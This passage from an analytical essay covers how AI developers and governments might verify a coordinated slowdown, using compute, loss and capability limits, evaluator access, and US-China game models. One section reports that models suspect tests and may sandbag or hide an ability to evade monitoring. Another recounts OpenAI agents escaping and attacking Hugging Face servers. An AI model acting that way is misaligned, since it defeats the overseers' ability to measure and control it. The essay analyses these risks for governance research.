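Brinsa complains that the public got a verdict without the evidence. Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding it, because publishing its best methods for automating research would speed up every rival. A verdict alone could be enough for competitors if the facts were clear and they trusted the evaluator. But the facts were unclear here, as METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. With that evidence redacted, a competitor that doubted the verdict had little to examine.

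OpenAI has also influenced a report. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than a thousand logs of its agents' activity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said the report left out nothing relevant to their conclusions, apart from cuts they had marked.

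Pressure on an evaluator can be less visible than a redaction. In the pilot at four companies, any participant could withdraw without the public knowing. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with companies had affected its judgment calls. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These compromises were reasonable for a first attempt, but a developer deciding whether to trust a rival needs such comparisons.

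### Telling a rival about a breach

An evaluator can report a breach without revealing how a company builds its models. If two developers have agreed to use at most a fifth of their computing power for capability research, the evaluator only has to say each month whether each developer stayed within the limit. A fixed schedule would also keep a developer from withdrawing unnoticed, because a missing report would be a warning.

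Such a report reassures a company more if a larger share of its rival's breaches would lead to a bad report. In the earlier assurance game, a company is careful only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival is careful too. Suppose its estimate starts at 60 percent, and the evaluator never makes a false accusation but catches only half of all breaches. A clean report then raises the estimate to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 percent, which is enough. If the rival can suppress half of the bad findings, only a quarter of breaches lead to a bad report. A clean report then raises the estimate only to two-thirds, which is not quite enough, so control over publication can cancel most of what good access achieves.

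In a prisoner's dilemma, the report would also have to trigger a penalty, such as the other companies resuming work.

The precautions against leaks could make the checks less reliable. According to Reuters, the ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee may speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Under the second rule, different people could judge each company by different standards. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. The rule would also make Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor impossible if it applied to whole organizations, but if it applied only to individuals, one organization could send separate teams that used the same tests.

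Competitors can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 with models that were already public. A rival has the expertise to find faults and good reason to look hard for them. But neither company learned anything about what the other was training. Extending the exchange to unreleased models would show each company how its progress compared with the other's, which in the 2013 race model can make both less careful. It would also raise antitrust concerns. An outsider could avoid much of this by examining both companies' models and reporting only whether they meet a standard.

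### Limiting computing power, loss or capability

Evaluators also need something definite to check. Computing power is attractive because it takes chips and electricity, which are hard to hide. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence that the amount used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

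Most of those Claude models would therefore fall below the threshold in the three state laws. A fixed limit also loosens as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every six months, then after two years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model that would have needed 16 times as much computing at the start.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies find better algorithms by running many experiments, so limiting the total computing power they use for capability research might work better than limiting each model. But outsiders would find a total limit harder to check, because the same chips can run experiments or serve customers.

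In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, and published it for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Unlike a count of operations, loss improves when a company finds better pretraining methods as well as when it uses more chips.

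Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a certain milestone. This resembles the rising safety threshold in the Fudenberg–Koh model.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. It misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists figures for four OpenAI models:

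| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of one by the research group Epoch AI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it combines many tests by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability, even when the models have not all taken the same tests. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

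A company could also change its loss by adjusting its training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI had partly paused this kind of training in August.

Anthropic would instead combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The two companies therefore agree that developers should publish more about their progress, and that the pace of development should depend on how well people can understand and oversee AI. They disagree about how much to rely on loss, though Pachocki never proposed using it alone. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they also disagree about when to slow down. Because each company calculates loss with its own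 code, outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not the loss values themselves.

Anthropic's measures are closer to the danger but easier to dispute. Solaiman points out that a model's performance depends on its harness, the software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks, and that a better harness can let a weaker model beat a stronger one. A company that wanted to stay under a capability limit could test its model with a poor harness. An embedded evaluator could prevent this by choosing the harness, though testing a complete agent is expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

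### Models that suspect a test

The main weakness of these tests is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and some mention this in their reasoning. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately do worse on a task. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and worried that such awareness could weaken the company's evidence.

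A capability limit makes the problem worse because a low score lets the company continue, so its managers would have little reason to ask whether the model had deliberately underperformed. Loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, because researchers calculate it from the probabilities that a raw model assigns to existing text, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals.

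Developers' main response is to rely less on staged tests. Anthropic wants to measure how well people oversee its agents' ordinary work and how much faster its research is actually going. OpenAI's plan to admit outside testers during training could also help, because the testers could compare successive versions of a model and notice if its scores fell just as its output began to mention being tested. METR can look for such remarks in models' raw reasoning, as long as they keep appearing there.

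Measuring a model's ability to evade monitoring is harder, because a model that is very good at it might also hide that ability. Pachocki's milestones for understanding and monitoring AI would have the same problem. A rival can therefore probably learn more from records of what a company's agents did outside tests than from a test score, but it has to rely on someone inside the company to read those records.

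## Developers in China and the limits of an American agreement

If every American frontier developer agreed to slow down and kept its word, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could still continue at full speed. This is probably the strongest objection to an agreement among American companies alone. Amodei accepts a version of it. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because slowing down more would put an authoritarian country ahead.

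### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the follower is three months behind when both sides develop at full speed. If the leader drops to half speed, the follower closes the gap by half a month every month and catches up after six months. In those six months the leader does three months' worth of development, so it gains three months for safety work, the same length as its original lead.

A milder slowdown makes the lead last longer but gains no more time. If the leader works at 80 percent of full speed, its lead lasts 15 months. It does 12 months' worth of development in that period, so it again gains three months, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted.

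The calculation changes if the follower learns from the leader's models, for instance by distillation. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from the leader's models and slows down in step with the leader. When the leader drops to half speed, the follower drops to 75 percent. The lead then lasts a year and provides six months of extra time. This estimate may be too generous, because a follower can keep learning for a while from models that are already public.

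A shortage of chips for the follower also helps the leader. If the shortage holds the follower to 80 percent of the leader's full speed, the leader can slow to 80 percent indefinitely and keep its lead. If the leader goes slower than that, the follower starts to catch up, and a gentle slowdown gives the leader more time than a sharp one.

| Follower | Leader's speed | Lead of three months lasts | Time gained |
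|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the leader | 50% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Independent of the leader | 0% | 3 months | 3 months |
| Gets half its progress from the leader | 50% | 12 months | 6 months |
| Short of chips, at 80% speed | 70% | 30 months | 9 months |
| Short of chips, at 80% speed | 50% | 10 months | 5 months |
| Short of chips, at 80% speed | 0% | 3.75 months | 3.75 months |

If a shortage of chips were the only difference between a follower and the leader, the gap between them would widen whenever both developed at full speed. A follower that keeps pace despite the shortage is presumably making up for it in another way, perhaps by copying the leader. If it is copying, it would also slow down somewhat when the leader did.

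All of this assumes that losing the lead would be a disaster. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies may be more eager than their government to build it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

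### How far behind Chinese developers are

The most recent estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis to calculate that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

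Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked only at cybersecurity and found a larger gap. Epoch published it a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two estimates differ in date as well as subject. The cybersecurity gap matters more to someone who shares Amodei's fear of AI agents taking over the internet, and it would allow about twice as much time.

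Neither estimate covers unreleased models, and the gap between those could be quite different. Suppose the public gap is three months. If the American company releases its models four months after finishing them and the Chinese company releases its own after one month, the Chinese company is six months behind. If the delays are swapped, the two companies are level. The public gap would also shrink if American companies held their models back longer for testing, even if their research had not slowed.

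Government policy could make the comparison harder. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese authorities have discussed restricting overseas access to the most capable Chinese models, while the United States has considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Either measure would keep a careful American developer from losing some customers to a Chinese rival. But the Chinese restrictions would also prevent American testers from measuring how capable the best Chinese models are.

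### Export controls

The United States is trying to preserve the lead by limiting China's supply of chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

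Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls may slow Chinese developers for some time. But according to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A shortage of chips may therefore hold Chinese developers back less than the hardware gap suggests.

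Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Chip controls can give American companies time to be careful, but nothing requires them to use it that way. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. A government that sees the lead this way has little reason to let companies give up part of it by slowing down.

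### What Chinese companies have promised

Chinese developers have made voluntary safety commitments too. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set that December through the AI Industry Alliance of China. Those commitments include testing their models for dangers.

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek all did badly in the July 2026 safety index. A careful company can still get a bad grade if it publishes little, but either way an American competitor has little evidence that it can trust these companies.

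Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one is still much better at hacking, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. But Moonshot did give up some capability for safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies will race regardless of the danger.

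### Talks between Washington and Beijing

According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the American and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the United States and China established a dialogue on superintelligence and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). By November 17, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

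Such a hotline could still be valuable. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese servers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an act of war. But neither side would learn from the hotline how fast the other is developing AI, so it can't support an agreement to slow down.

On September 26, just after the summit, Trump ruled out going much further. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and compared fears about AI to what he called hoaxes, such as global warming. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him on working with China: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Amodei thinks a lead gives a country time to work on safety, whereas Trump sees it as a reason not to cooperate. The Fudenberg–Koh model predicts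 something like Trump's reaction, since a leader that is far ahead loses more by letting its rival catch up.

The talks nevertheless continued. Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. This limit applies to how armies use AI and does not require developers to slow down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

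### Whether self-interest could lead to a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that both governments could come to want a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

In the paper's model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1. Its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the rival gets nothing if *W* is 1. If a superintelligence is uncontrolled, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing this disaster, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins causes no disaster, but a state is more likely to win if it races.

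In a winner-takes-all race between two equally strong states, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, each state has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 if both pause. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 percent. If a disaster is as bad as victory is good (*C* = 1), the expected payoff from racing is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so both states race. If a disaster is twice as bad, the payoff from racing is only 0.45, and each state prefers to pause as long as the other does.

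For equal states, the switch comes when *C* is about 1.6. When it is above 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between these values the states are in an assurance game. The paper's formulas give different ranges when one state is ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
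|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The last row gives the objection about China some support. A state that is far ahead can accept a pause, but its rival would probably lose if both were careful, so it has more reason to gamble. An American government with a large lead could be right to fear that China would use an American pause to overtake it. The follower joins a pause only if its fear of disaster is much stronger than the leader's needs to be.

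Both states are easier to persuade if winning matters less. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, equal states will pause together once *C* reaches about 0.8, half the earlier figure. Whether a moratorium is possible therefore depends a good deal on what a lead is worth, which Bauschard questions. It also depends on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, *C* would have to reach about 2.9.

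The model favors pausing in one important way. If both states pause in the model, one of them still eventually builds a superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. A moratorium that ended without a solution to the safety problem would be worth less to both states. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: the states choose only once, agree on how bad a disaster would be, and cannot take the middle course of continuing development with extra safety work.

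The paper's case that a moratorium is becoming more likely is weaker than its mathematics. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. But the polls are largely American, so they provide little evidence of the Chinese government's views, and Trump's comparison with hoaxes suggests that some powerful people in Washington do not share the fear.

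### The temptation to cheat

Critics of a moratorium argue that each state would gain too much by secretly continuing development and that the other could not detect it. Roussel and colleagues concede that weak verification could prevent a pause even when both states want one.

Their model can show how much trust the states would need. If a disaster would be twice as bad as victory would be good, each of two equal states must be at least 79 percent sure that the other will pause. If it would be five times as bad, 20 percent is enough, because even a state that cheated successfully would take a terrible risk. Poor verification is therefore a strong objection if governments think a disaster would be moderately bad, but a much weaker one if they think it could end their countries.

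Checking compliance would be difficult in either case. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are imprecise. Inspectors can look for large data centers, but only evaluators working inside the companies could tell what the chips were doing. Each government would have to let people its rival trusted into its most valuable companies. Trump rejected this kind of openness in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

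Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If both countries stopped but a follower three months behind secretly continued at full speed, it would catch up in three months. Inspectors who came twice a year might not arrive until the follower was ahead. A larger gap between the two countries would give inspectors more time, but the follower would have to agree to stay further behind.
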